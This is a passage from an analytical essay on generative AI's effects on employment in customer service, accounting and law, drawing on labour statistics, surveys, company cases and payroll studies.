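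Bilingual representatives could lose pay without losing their jobs. Suppose one earns 5 percent more than the median American representative, about $2,240 extra a year, because she speaks Spanish. Once software lets colleagues who don't speak Spanish take Spanish calls, her employer has less reason to pay the extra, at least to new hires. A bilingual paralegal is in a better position if her work includes noticing when a client has misunderstood a legal term. If she mainly translates letters, software can already do much of that work.

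## Jobs in call centres, at home and abroad

Whether representatives keep their jobs depends on how many hours of their work AI takes over, and the resolution rate usually overstates that. For example, a company might get 100 cases an hour that take representatives an average of ten minutes each, or 1,000 minutes in all. If an AI agent settles 60 of those cases and the other 40 take 15 minutes each, representatives still have 600 minutes of work. The resolution rate is 60 percent, but human work has fallen by only 40 percent.

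If AI settles a share *s* of cases, the remaining cases take a share *d* longer than the old average, and the number of cases grows by a share *v*, human work changes by a factor of

$$(1+v)(1-s)(1+d)$$

If the number of cases stays the same, the staff's workload in the example falls to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of its previous level. The number of cases would have to rise by two thirds to keep the staff as busy as before.

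If the 40 hard cases always took 15 minutes each, the 60 easy ones took less than seven minutes each and made up only 40 percent of the original work. A failed attempt by the AI can add more time, as it did at Alibaba, where such chats took 19 percent longer. If each of the 40 hard cases took that much longer, representatives would have 714 minutes of work instead of 600, and the saving would shrink from 40 percent to 29 percent.

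An employer can make cuts of this size without dismissing anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year for American representatives, or about 11 percent of the jobs, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. If employers filled none of these openings, the occupation would shrink by 40 percent in four to five years. A single call centre can shrink faster, because some of its staff also leave for the same job at another company.

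### The American figures

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Employers could have reduced the number this much by leaving fewer than half of a normal year's openings unfilled.

Those figures come from a survey of employers. A separate government survey asks households about their jobs, and FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives its annual averages for full-time representatives.

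| Year | Full-time representatives | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,863,000 | – |
| 2022 | 2,097,000 | +13% |
| 2023 | 2,157,000 | +3% |
| 2024 | 1,936,000 | −10% |
| 2025 | 1,928,000 | −0.4% |

In this survey, nearly all the loss came in 2024, and there were still more full-time representatives in 2025 than in 2021. The two surveys may show the same fall at different times. The employer survey combines about three years of responses, so a sudden drop shows up gradually. The household survey shows changes sooner, but it covers few people in any one occupation, so its figures vary more.

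More recent payroll data show a decline in business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centres. The industry employed 656,800 people in May 2025, according to FRED's *All Employees, Business Support Services* (2025), and 639,800 in December, according to the 2026 release. Employment fell 2.6 percent over those seven months, mostly before September. The comparison is rough because the Bureau revises these figures and only about a third of the industry's employees are customer service representatives. These representatives are among the lowest paid in the occupation, with a median wage of $17.68 an hour, compared with $21.53 for all representatives.

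### What managers report

In the summer of 2026, Gartner asked 275 heads of customer service whether AI had reduced their staff. Twenty-one percent said it had, by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months (Gibson 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). If all 275 organisations are the same size, that comes to about 3.5 percent of their combined staff, or a little over 2 percent a year. The share of jobs lost is higher if the organisations that made cuts are larger than the rest.

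Managers mostly avoid layoffs. Twenty percent reported forced reductions, while 45 percent reported a hiring freeze and 39 percent were moving representatives to other parts of the business. A freeze takes months to reduce headcount, so the 21 percent figure may understate how many organisations will end up with fewer staff.

The share that had made cuts was almost the same in October 2025, at 20 percent (Gartner, 2025). With samples of about 300, however, the surveys could have missed a change of several points. In the 2025 survey, 55 percent of managers said they had kept staffing stable while handling more customers, which shows how AI can hold back employment without any company reporting a cut.

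A later release, apparently from the same survey, seems to contradict this. Gartner (2026) reports that 63 percent of managers were reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left. If the same 321 managers answered both questions, at least 18 percent said both that staffing was stable and that they were reducing it. Presumably many were describing a plan that had not yet had much effect.

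The same release reports that 85 percent of managers were adding tasks to representatives' jobs and 75 percent were moving some representatives into new roles. Gartner presents this as more valuable work, but it may also mean fewer people have more to do. The survey did not include representatives.

Some managers have already regretted their cuts. In the 2026 survey, 7 percent of organisations had rehired people after earlier cuts. That equals a third of the number that had cut staff because of AI, although some of the rehiring may have followed cuts made for other reasons.

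### Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

People on both sides of the argument about AI and jobs often cite the payments company Klarna. In early 2024 it launched an AI agent built on OpenAI's technology. The agent worked at all hours, in 23 markets and more than 35 languages, and had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, according to OpenAI. Klarna claimed that the agent did the work of 700 full-time representatives and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff.

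I am not sure what Klarna's figure of 700 representatives means. If each is available for 28 hours a week, as in the earlier staffing example, 700 of them provide about 85,000 hours a month, or 2.2 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Klarna also claimed that customers used to need 11 minutes to settle an issue. Representatives can handle several chats at once, which explains some of the gap, and many of the conversations were probably too simple to have taken a person 11 minutes.

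In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, blamed the AI's lower quality on too much focus on cost, Fortune (2025) reported. The company began hiring freelance representatives but did not replace employees who left other roles. Three months later, according to OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said the AI agent was handling 1.3 million cases a month, equal to the work of about 800 people. At the 2024 ratio of conversations to workers, 1.3 million conversations would have equalled the work of only about 400 people. Klarna may count cases differently from conversations, but the comparison shows how much these claims depend on the counting method.

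By November 2025, Klarna said its AI agent was doing the work of 853 representatives and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna also went back to hiring people for difficult conversations, and IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) listed it among the companies that had changed course. By Klarna's own count, though, its AI agent was doing more work after the reported reversal than before it.

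According to Fortune (2026), Siemiatkowski expects Klarna's total staff to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20 percent leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would have 1,920 employees after two years, so the plan leaves room for some hiring. Klarna had also outsourced some of its customer service. When AI takes over that work, the jobs are lost at another company, often in another country.

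Salesforce, which sells business software, made a much larger cut to its own customer support staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that their number had fallen from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to Customer Experience Dive. The remaining 5,000 share their work with AI agents (Fortune, 2026). Salesforce sells AI agents, so Benioff had a reason to publicise the cut. The company told reporters at the time that it had moved hundreds of support staff to other departments and no longer replaced support engineers who left, so not all of the 4,000 lost jobs were dismissals.

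In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new AI voice system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

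The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week hardly justified cutting 45 jobs. If each call lasted ten minutes, the calls would take 333 hours, enough to occupy about 12 people who are each available for 28 hours a week. To occupy 45 people, each call would have had to last 38 minutes.

### The global decline

A worldwide count of jobs includes cuts that fall on another company's staff. Revelio Labs, which estimates employment largely from online professional profiles, found that global call-centre headcount in October 2026 was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Many call-centre workers have no such profile or rarely update it, so I trust the direction of the change more than the exact percentage.

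In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent. Those eight are weaker evidence than they may seem, because one sharp drop would make four consecutive readings lower than the year before. But the yearly falls have been getting larger, and the latest is the largest so far, so the decline has not stopped.

The decline in call-centre jobs began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, these jobs used to grow in step with other office and administrative jobs, but since ChatGPT appeared they have stalled or declined while other white-collar work there has kept growing. A general slump in those countries is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this does not show that AI is the cause.

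Few people who leave call centres move up to better jobs. In the middle-income countries, 10.8 percent of those who change jobs go into technical support, software and data, or "customer success" (helping business clients get more out of a product). Median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent in those moves. Half of those who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. The growth of better-paid office work therefore helps the economy of a country like the Philippines more than it helps the call-centre workers who lose their jobs.

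### Why the Philippines is still growing

Philippine contact centres and related back-office firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Those 60,000 jobs are a small part of the world total, which can fall even as the Philippines gains jobs. The research firm Cavell estimates that there were 15.3 million human contact-centre workers worldwide in 2025, according to Human Resources Director. If that total fell by 2 percent in a year, the world would lose about 306,000 jobs, and the Philippines could still gain 60,000 if other countries lost 366,000.

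Companies can also combine AI with offshoring. If an American company closed a call centre with 100 representatives, gave 40 percent of the work to AI and sent the rest to Manila, the Philippines would gain 60 jobs and the other 40 would disappear. The pay gap makes this attractive. Filipino call-centre workers earn from 15,000 to over 120,000 pesos a month (about $243 to $1,948), compared with an American average of about $2,866, according to Rogelberg in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

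Low pay also protects some Filipino jobs from AI. A representative on 15,000 pesos a month earns about $1.40 an hour. If she handles four calls an hour, her wages come to 35 cents a call, well below the $1.50 to $2 that Zendesk charges for each query its AI resolves. The client pays much more than 35 cents, because the outsourcing company also charges for supervision, offices and profit. At the top of the pay range, wages alone come to about $2.80 a call. If AI could do the work of well-paid Filipino specialists, its lower price could therefore threaten their jobs sooner than those of beginners.

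Revelio counts call-centre jobs, while the Philippine figure comes from the industry's own association and includes back-office work such as health-care administration, which may be growing faster than phone support. Both sources could be right about the Philippines even if the number of people answering phones there has stopped rising.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, offers a more optimistic explanation: AI makes each call cheaper, so companies buy more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that Britain burned more coal once steam engines used it more efficiently. It is a version of Bessen's argument about cotton, and it may partly explain the growth in the Philippines. But that growth alone can't establish it, because jobs moving from richer countries would have the same effect even if the number of calls stayed the same. If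 cheaper calls were creating enough demand to outweigh automation, the number of call-centre jobs worldwide should be rising too.

Slok also points to unemployment, which is near 5 percent in the Philippines and 6 percent in India, lower in both countries than in 2021 (Apollo (2026)). This is weak evidence about call centres, partly because the pandemic had put many people out of work in 2021. The outsourcing industry also employs just 1.9 million of the roughly 50 million people in the Philippine labour force. If it lost a tenth of those jobs and nobody found other work, unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points.

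Job growth in Philippine outsourcing has already slowed. By Slok's figures, employment in the industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, an average increase of around 7 percent a year, but it grew by 3.7 percent in 2025. The Straits Times points out that proposals in Washington to discourage offshoring could also lead clients to postpone expansion before any law passes, and that the resulting slowdown would be easy to mistake for an effect of automation.

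#### Beginners and remaining staff

Total employment can rise even as fewer jobs go to beginners. The Manila Times (2026) cites research at the International Monetary Fund that found that outsourcing, especially call centres, has the highest share of Philippine jobs at risk of displacement. It also found that firms adopting automation had tended to hire people rather than dismiss them. Nobody has published Philippine outsourcing employment by age, so it is unclear whether beginners are getting fewer of the new jobs. About 850,000 people graduate in the country each year.

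The newspaper also interviewed a man it calls Jose, who spent more than a decade at a large outsourcing firm. From about 2022 the firm automated his department's routine reports on staff performance. It stopped hiring from outside and moved people between departments, and by 2025 it had cut half of Jose's department. The remaining staff took over whatever the software could not do. Jose said the firm recorded the job losses as redundancies without mentioning AI, so the labour department would not learn the reason. This is one person's account, and his department did not answer calls, but it describes how a firm can cut office staff while its total headcount grows.

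### India, South Africa and Jamaica

India was the largest employer of call-centre workers until the Philippines overtook it about 15 years ago. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (June 2026) described automation as starting to replace tasks that outsourcing workers in both countries had done. Slok's unemployment figure is even less informative for India than for the Philippines, because call centres employ a tiny part of its labour force of several hundred million.

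Jamaica's industry is smaller and has clearly lost jobs. In July 2026 its trade association brought back its founding president to revive the sector, and Sharma's *QA: How Jamaica Plans to Win Back 10K BPO Jobs* (2026) reports a goal of regaining 10,000 jobs. Some of the lost work may have gone to cheaper countries rather than to AI. Either way, growth in the Philippines is a poor guide to smaller outsourcing countries.

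South Africa's call-centre sector is growing fast. But Whitehead (2026) writes in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* that AI takes the routine calls and leaves representatives with harder problems that take longer. A representative who used to take six 10-minute calls an hour might now take four 15-minute calls. If her manager still expects six, she has to rush the cases that most need her time. Even with a fair target, she loses the easy calls that gave her a rest between angry customers.

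Von Maltitz (2026) writes in *AI could reduce call centre job churn* that phone work already has some of the highest staff turnover of any job. He runs 1Stream, a supplier to the industry, and argues that AI could reduce the turnover and the mental strain on South Africa's young, first-time workers. That is possible if AI helps them with difficult calls and managers allow more time for each one. But high turnover also makes it easy to cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If a call centre loses a third of its staff each year, a one-year hiring freeze removes a third of its jobs, and the young people it would have hired have to find their first job elsewhere.

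## Jobs and junior hiring in accounting and law

In the year to May 2025, employment in the United States fell by a larger percentage among bookkeeping clerks than among customer service representatives. The number of accountants hardly changed, and the numbers of lawyers and paralegals grew. The 2024 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, and the 2025 figures come from its next annual release.

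| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change in jobs | Change in median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,455,770 | 1,373,680 | −5.6% | +3.0% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,448,290 | 1,449,500 | +0.1% | +2.4% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 367,220 | 392,880 | +7.0% | +3.1% |
| Lawyers | 747,750 | 754,500 | +0.9% | +5.6% |
| All occupations | 154,187,380 | 155,495,730 | +0.8% | +3.0% |

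Clerks lost about 82,000 jobs in one year. Autor and Thompson report that the number of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent between 1980 and 2018, or about 1 percent a year. The latest fall was more than five times as fast, though one year's change in this survey is only a rough guide. Clerks' pay rose no faster than the median for all workers, so there is no sign yet that their remaining work has become more valuable.

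American employers had one paralegal for every 2.04 lawyers in 2024 and one for every 1.92 in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI replaces unlicensed staff first. Perhaps a paralegal with AI can now do drafting that firms used to give to first-year lawyers, who are paid much more, but the survey behind these figures doesn't show whether this is happening. It also undercounts lawyers because it leaves out partners in unincorporated firms.

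The American legal services industry as a whole has kept growing since then. It employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, roughly 20,800 more than a year earlier (Mehta, 2026, *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*). By September it had added jobs for six months in a row (Law360, *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth*). In October it added 2,400 more and employment reached a record high (Law360, *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*). Mehta points out that the total could keep rising even if firms moved away from traditional support jobs.

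Most of the new jobs in American accounting firms are not for accountants. The firms had 88,100 more jobs in 2025 than in 2021, an increase of 8.8 percent, according to CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted*. Accountants and auditors filled only 3,930 of the additional jobs, and the firms added far more people in sales, finance, technology and project management. Only about 330,500 accountants and auditors work in these firms. Most other accountants and auditors work for companies in other industries or for government.

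Employment growth in accounting has also slowed. In FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026), the employment index for accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll firms rose by 7 percent in 2022 and by only 1 percent in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the growth since 2021 came in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

### Graduates at the big accounting firms

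As in call centres, beginners can lose out while total employment holds steady. In accounting, a shortage of graduates makes this harder to see. American colleges produce fewer accounting graduates than they did a decade ago, and many in the profession believe this is partly because the licence has usually required a fifth year of study.

Stable graduate hiring during a shortage is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. Suppose a firm wants 100 graduates a year but can find only 80. If AI reduces the number it needs to 80, the firm still hires 80, and the 20 unfilled vacancies disappear. Hiring falls only if AI reduces the need further.

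The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are the largest recruiters. PwC cut its British entry-level intake from 1,500 to 1,300 in 2025, as Mousicos reported in *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development* (2025). Its UK chief executive, Marco Amitrano, mainly blamed a slow economy but also said that AI was reshaping jobs. In the United States, PwC planned to cut graduate hiring by a third over three years. That is about 13 percent a year if spread evenly, close to the British cut.

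The firm's leaders in the two countries now describe junior hiring differently. In August 2026 its US chief executive, Paul Griggs, said that PwC was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*. Two months later Amitrano said he expected the hiring of young people to "push back up" across professional services and disagreed that AI would reduce it, according to Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*. He again blamed economic instability and low investment.

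PwC's British intake was about 1,300 again in 2026, so the decline there has stopped, but the recovery is only a forecast. The firm had not settled its 2027 numbers when Amitrano spoke. He has a reason to sound encouraging, since PwC wants good students to apply.

Too few people were leaving Deloitte's British audit practice. In June 2026 it offered voluntary redundancy to up to 175 auditors, according to *Deloitte UK to shed up to 175 auditors in voluntary job cuts* (Booth, 2026). Accounting firms hire large groups of graduates on the assumption that many will leave once they qualify. If a firm hires 1,000 a year and they stay four years on average, it employs 4,000 of them at a time. If they start staying five years, the number grows to 5,000 unless the firm cuts its intake to 800. That cut removes a fifth of the openings for beginners, even though AI has not taken over any of the firm's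 work.

AI could still be an indirect cause of the slower departures if it makes companies less willing to hire newly qualified accountants. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) attributes the slowdown to both automation and the weak economy.

### New lawyers and paralegals

American law graduates have done well by most measures. According to *Jobs & JDs*, a report by the legal careers association NALP (Gray and Taylor, 2026), 92.8 percent of 2025 graduates whose status was known had jobs ten months after graduating, the second-highest rate on record. A record 84.6 percent had jobs that require a lawyer's licence. The share in jobs where a law degree helps but a licence isn't required fell to 5.9 percent, the lowest since 2002. This share usually falls in a good year because most graduates prefer to work as lawyers, so the drop may not be a sign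 that licences protect jobs.

The number of graduates with jobs fell by 7.7 percent, to 32,619, while the class shrank by 7.0 percent. When nearly all graduates find work, a smaller class fills fewer jobs even if employers want to hire just as many people. Gray and Taylor instead describe the fall as a shrinking market that a smaller class was able to absorb. Law firms accounted for only about a third of the fall. The federal government hired 37 percent fewer graduates after a hiring freeze in January 2025, and public interest organisations hired 14 percent fewer as they lost funding.

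The biggest law firms give a better measure of demand, because they commonly pay beginners $225,000 a year and have no trouble finding applicants. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates, 7.5 percent fewer than the year before and the first drop since the class of 2014. They still hired two thirds more than in 2014. These firms recruit mainly through summer jobs for students, often arranged two years before graduation, so they made many of these hiring decisions in 2023. The summer classes have shrunk since then, which suggests hiring will fall again for the class of 2026. Gray and Taylor ask whether generative AI is partly responsible, but they don't claim to know. Hiring by law firms also dropped in 2010 and 2015.

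Some of the same firms are competing for engineers. The American firm Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology jobs at its new AI subsidiary in September 2026, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026). Few law graduates could fill these jobs, and 14 openings at one firm would not make up for the 540 graduate posts that disappeared across the largest firms.

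MinterEllison, a large Australian law firm, has openly blamed AI for cutting its graduate places from over 100 to 72, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). Its rivals have attributed their cuts to seasonal changes or to overhiring after the pandemic. They may be right, or they may prefer not to tell clients and students that software now does the work.

#### The British paralegal figures

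Advertised paralegal jobs in Britain fell by 61 percent on one job site, Adzuna, between August 2023 and mid-2026, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026). The figure comes from GenieAI, a legal technology company that counted listings on three sites. Over the past year, listings fell by about 21 percent on all three, compared with 7.1 percent for vacancies in the whole economy. Meanwhile, the number of practising solicitors in England and Wales rose by 3.1 percent to a record 176,440.

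GenieAI concludes that AI is displacing the most junior people in the profession. The company benefits if law firms believe this, and its own figures leave room for doubt. If Adzuna's listings fell by 61 percent in total and by about 21 percent in the last year, they had already fallen by about half by mid-2025, when AI was much worse at legal work.

The comparison with solicitors is also misleading, because it compares a number of job advertisements with a number of people. Suppose a firm employs 100 paralegals and advertises 25 jobs a year to replace those who leave. If it advertises only ten, a 60 percent drop, it could be cutting its staff by 15 people a year. But if only ten people leave, those ten advertisements are enough to keep the staff at 100. Low turnover, which Deloitte reported as a problem among its auditors, would reduce advertisements in this way without reducing staff.

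Any fall in junior hiring will affect the number of solicitors only after a delay, because most of those now on the register started training years ago. Paralegals in England can count their work towards qualifying, so if firms really are hiring far fewer of them, one effect will be that fewer people become solicitors later in the decade.

### When ten hours become two

Law firms traditionally have a few partners, who own the firm, and many junior lawyers below them. The firm charges clients for each hour a junior works and pays the junior less than it charges. The partners keep the difference, so each partner earns more by keeping more juniors busy. Lawyers call this arrangement the pyramid.

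Suppose a client pays $300 an hour for a junior who costs the firm $120 an hour, including her desk and benefits. Reviewing a set of contracts takes her ten hours without AI and two with it. The table excludes the cost of the software because it is small (Astra for Law averaged about $7 per test assignment).

| Arrangement | Fee | Cost of the junior's time | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours, billed by the hour | $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
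| Two hours, billed by the hour | $600 | $240 | $360 |
| Two hours, same fee agreed in advance | $3,000 | $240 | $2,760 |
| Two hours, fee agreed at half the old price | $1,500 | $240 | $1,260 |

A firm that bills by the hour loses 80 percent of its profit on the task. If it can't find other work for the junior, it still has to pay her for the eight hours she saved, and the task loses $600. Clients would have to order five times as much of this work to keep her busy with it. To earn its old profit from two hours, the firm would have to charge $1,020 an hour for a beginner, which few clients would accept.

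A firm has little reason to use AI on work it bills by the hour, unless clients insist or a competitor charges less. A fixed fee reverses the incentive. At any fee between $2,040 and $3,000, the client pays less than before and the firm earns more. Only the junior is worse off, because she is no longer needed for 80 percent of this work. Clients who push for fixed fees may therefore speed up the loss of junior jobs.

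Accounting firms often agree on the fee for an audit or a tax return in advance, so they can profit immediately when the work takes fewer hours. If the Big Four have cut graduate hiring more readily than law firms, this may be one reason.

The savings across a whole job are smaller than in the example, because juniors also do work that AI doesn't shorten. If 40 percent of their hours go on tasks like this one, AI saves 32 percent of their time, and 68 people can do the work of 100. On those assumptions, a cut the size of MinterEllison's would make sense if the amount of work stayed the same.

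Checking the AI's output shifts some work from junior to senior staff. If a senior lawyer who charges $700 an hour spends an extra hour on it, a client billed by the hour pays $1,300 instead of $600. The firm then needs more senior time for each hour of junior time, but it also still needs a supply of future senior lawyers.

### Learning the job without doing it

Junior lawyers and accountants learn largely from the routine work that AI is taking over. A lawyer who has read 500 leases knows what a normal repair clause looks like, so she notices an odd one. She needs the same skill to check a lease that AI has drafted, but she may never learn it if AI reads the 500 leases for her.

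Reviewing tax returns might teach beginners some of the same things as preparing them, but faster. In the tax firm described earlier, a preparer who spends four hours on each return completes 400 a year, while a reviewer who spends half an hour on each completes 3,200 and would see eight times as many unusual cases. But a finished return doesn't show why the preparer rejected other ways of treating an expense, and a beginner may not realise there was a choice.

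The evidence on how AI affects beginners is mixed. Junior accountants tended to accept the software's doubtful suggestions, but law students and some customer support representatives kept their gains after they lost access to AI. None of these studies followed beginners for the years it takes to become a partner or run an audit.

Hourly billing used to hide the cost of training, because a client who paid for ten hours of contract review was also paying to train a beginner. If AI does most of the review, the firm has to pay for that training itself. In the example, a firm that still gets its $3,000 fee could spend the eight saved hours on training and earn the same $1,800 as before. With the same training and a $1,500 fee, it would earn only $300. Firms can most easily afford to train people in the first few years, before competition lowers fees.

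The Big Four have a reason to train graduates themselves rather than leave it to competitors. Ward-Brennan reports that they train thousands, knowing that many will leave, because some rise to senior jobs at companies that become clients. Many other employers have no such programmes and rely on hiring people the Big Four have trained, so smaller intakes at the Big Four would eventually leave those employers short of experienced accountants too.

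How serious that shortage becomes depends on how good AI is by then. Suppose a law firm hires 100 graduates a year and ten of them become partners a decade later. If it hires 72, it can expect about seven. That is a problem if the firm still needs ten partners in 2036, but not if AI has taken over much of the senior lawyers' work too. A firm that cuts its intake today is betting on the second outcome, and will have trouble reversing the decision because the graduates who were never hired won't have ten years' experience.

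The Big Four accounting firms have all recently overhauled their British graduate training or are doing so now, with more emphasis on what Ward-Brennan calls "human skills". It is too early to know whether this works. British trainees usually take about three years to qualify as chartered accountants, so most of those who started under the new programmes in 2026 will not qualify until about 2029. Even then, exam results will show only that they know the rules. A better test would be to give them accounts with planted errors and see whether they find as many as colleagues who trained by preparing accounts themselves.

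## Whether AI is the cause

Call-centre jobs, bookkeeping jobs and graduate places at some large firms have become scarcer since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Interest rates, tax rules and working habits also changed in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that AI is the cause. A better test is to compare workers in the same economy who differ in how much AI could have affected them.

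### The case for other causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and took them from near zero to over 5 percent by the summer of 2023. When borrowing is expensive, companies expand less, and many stop filling vacancies. Many companies were also overstaffed by then because they had hired heavily during the recovery from the pandemic. The household survey fits this explanation, since it found more full-time representatives in 2025 than in 2021, even after the sharp fall in 2024.

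A general hiring slowdown can look like an effect of AI because it hurts beginners most. Many warehouse workers start at 18 and are already employed at 22, while most accountants can't start until they have a degree. If every employer stopped hiring, the number of 22-year-old accountants would fall much faster than the number of 22-year-old warehouse workers. Accounting is also more exposed to AI, so the faster fall could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

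Remote work may have made offshoring easier too. A company that has learned to manage representatives who work from home can also manage staff in Manila. Philippine outsourcing was still growing in 2025, while American business support firms were shrinking.

A change in tax law made software developers more expensive to employ. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for software development over at least five years instead of taking it at once. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on American developers made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in 2025. The tax may have reduced the number of programming jobs, but it can hardly explain a fall in the number of bookkeepers.

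Companies' own explanations don't settle whether AI caused job losses. A chief executive would rather tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary than that he hired too many, and Salesforce sells the AI agents it credits for its job cuts. Commonwealth Bank attributed 45 redundancies to an AI voice system and then had to withdraw them. Other employers may prefer not to mention AI, as the former outsourcing worker in the Philippines said of his firm.

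Some of the best evidence against AI as the cause comes from the period before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) documents a decline in exposed jobs during that period. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind in a similar way around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

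### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Customer service representatives, bookkeeping clerks, accountants and paralegals are in the most exposed fifth, and lawyers are in the next.

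Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent.

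The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated monthly, shows that employment among customer support representatives fell noticeably for people under about 30 and grew in every older age group. The dashboard charts four occupations separately, but not accounting. The payroll study therefore supports a fall in jobs for young representatives, but for young accountants it shows only that they belong to a group whose employment has fallen.

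#### Checking the rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of the other explanations by adjusting for them. The table compares job growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in job growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
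| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference because higher rates mainly hurt other occupations, such as construction, which is very sensitive to them and has little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and may miss how the latest rises affected office work. According to Meng and Chen, Tucker used government records in a Census Bureau working paper and found a 12.4 percent decline for exposed workers aged 22 to 24, attributing up to a quarter of it to interest rates.

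The tax change and overhiring by technology companies don't explain much of the gap either. In the main sample, leaving out technology firms reduces the gap only from 19 points to 17, and leaving out computer occupations barely changes it.

Overhiring during the pandemic explains part of the fall. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, a process roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and the gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall.

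Education is the hardest explanation to rule out, because adjusting for it halves the gap. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjusted figure is the better one. But AI may be best at the knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Among occupations that employ few graduates, those most exposed to AI also did worse, which is evidence that education is not the whole explanation. With all three adjustments, the estimate of the gap is too imprecise to distinguish a fall of 19 points from no fall.

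#### Comparisons within a firm

Young people in exposed jobs might simply work for firms that are doing badly. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared different kinds of job at the same firm in the same month. If *y* is the number of young workers at firm *f* in exposure group *q* in month *t*, they estimate

$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}]=\alpha_{f,q}+\beta_{f,t}+\gamma_{q,t}$$

The first term accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs, and the second accounts for anything that affects the whole firm in that month, such as a lost client. The third is the change in an exposed group relative to the least exposed one. For example, a bank might have 100 young people in exposed jobs and 50 in the least exposed ones, then 72 and 40 after a bad year. The exposed group shrank by 28 percent and the least exposed group by 20 percent, so the relative fall is 10 percent (0.72/0.80 = 0.90).

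By June 2026, this relative fall was about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and 11 percent for the next. The estimate for the most exposed fifth is sensitive to the data and methods used. It was 11 percent in the 2025 version of the study, which included only larger firms. With the same restriction, but newer data and better matching of job titles to occupations, it is 5 percent and could easily be due to chance. The fall in the second most exposed fifth is robust, but customer service representatives, bookkeeping clerks, accountants and paralegals are all in the most exposed fifth.

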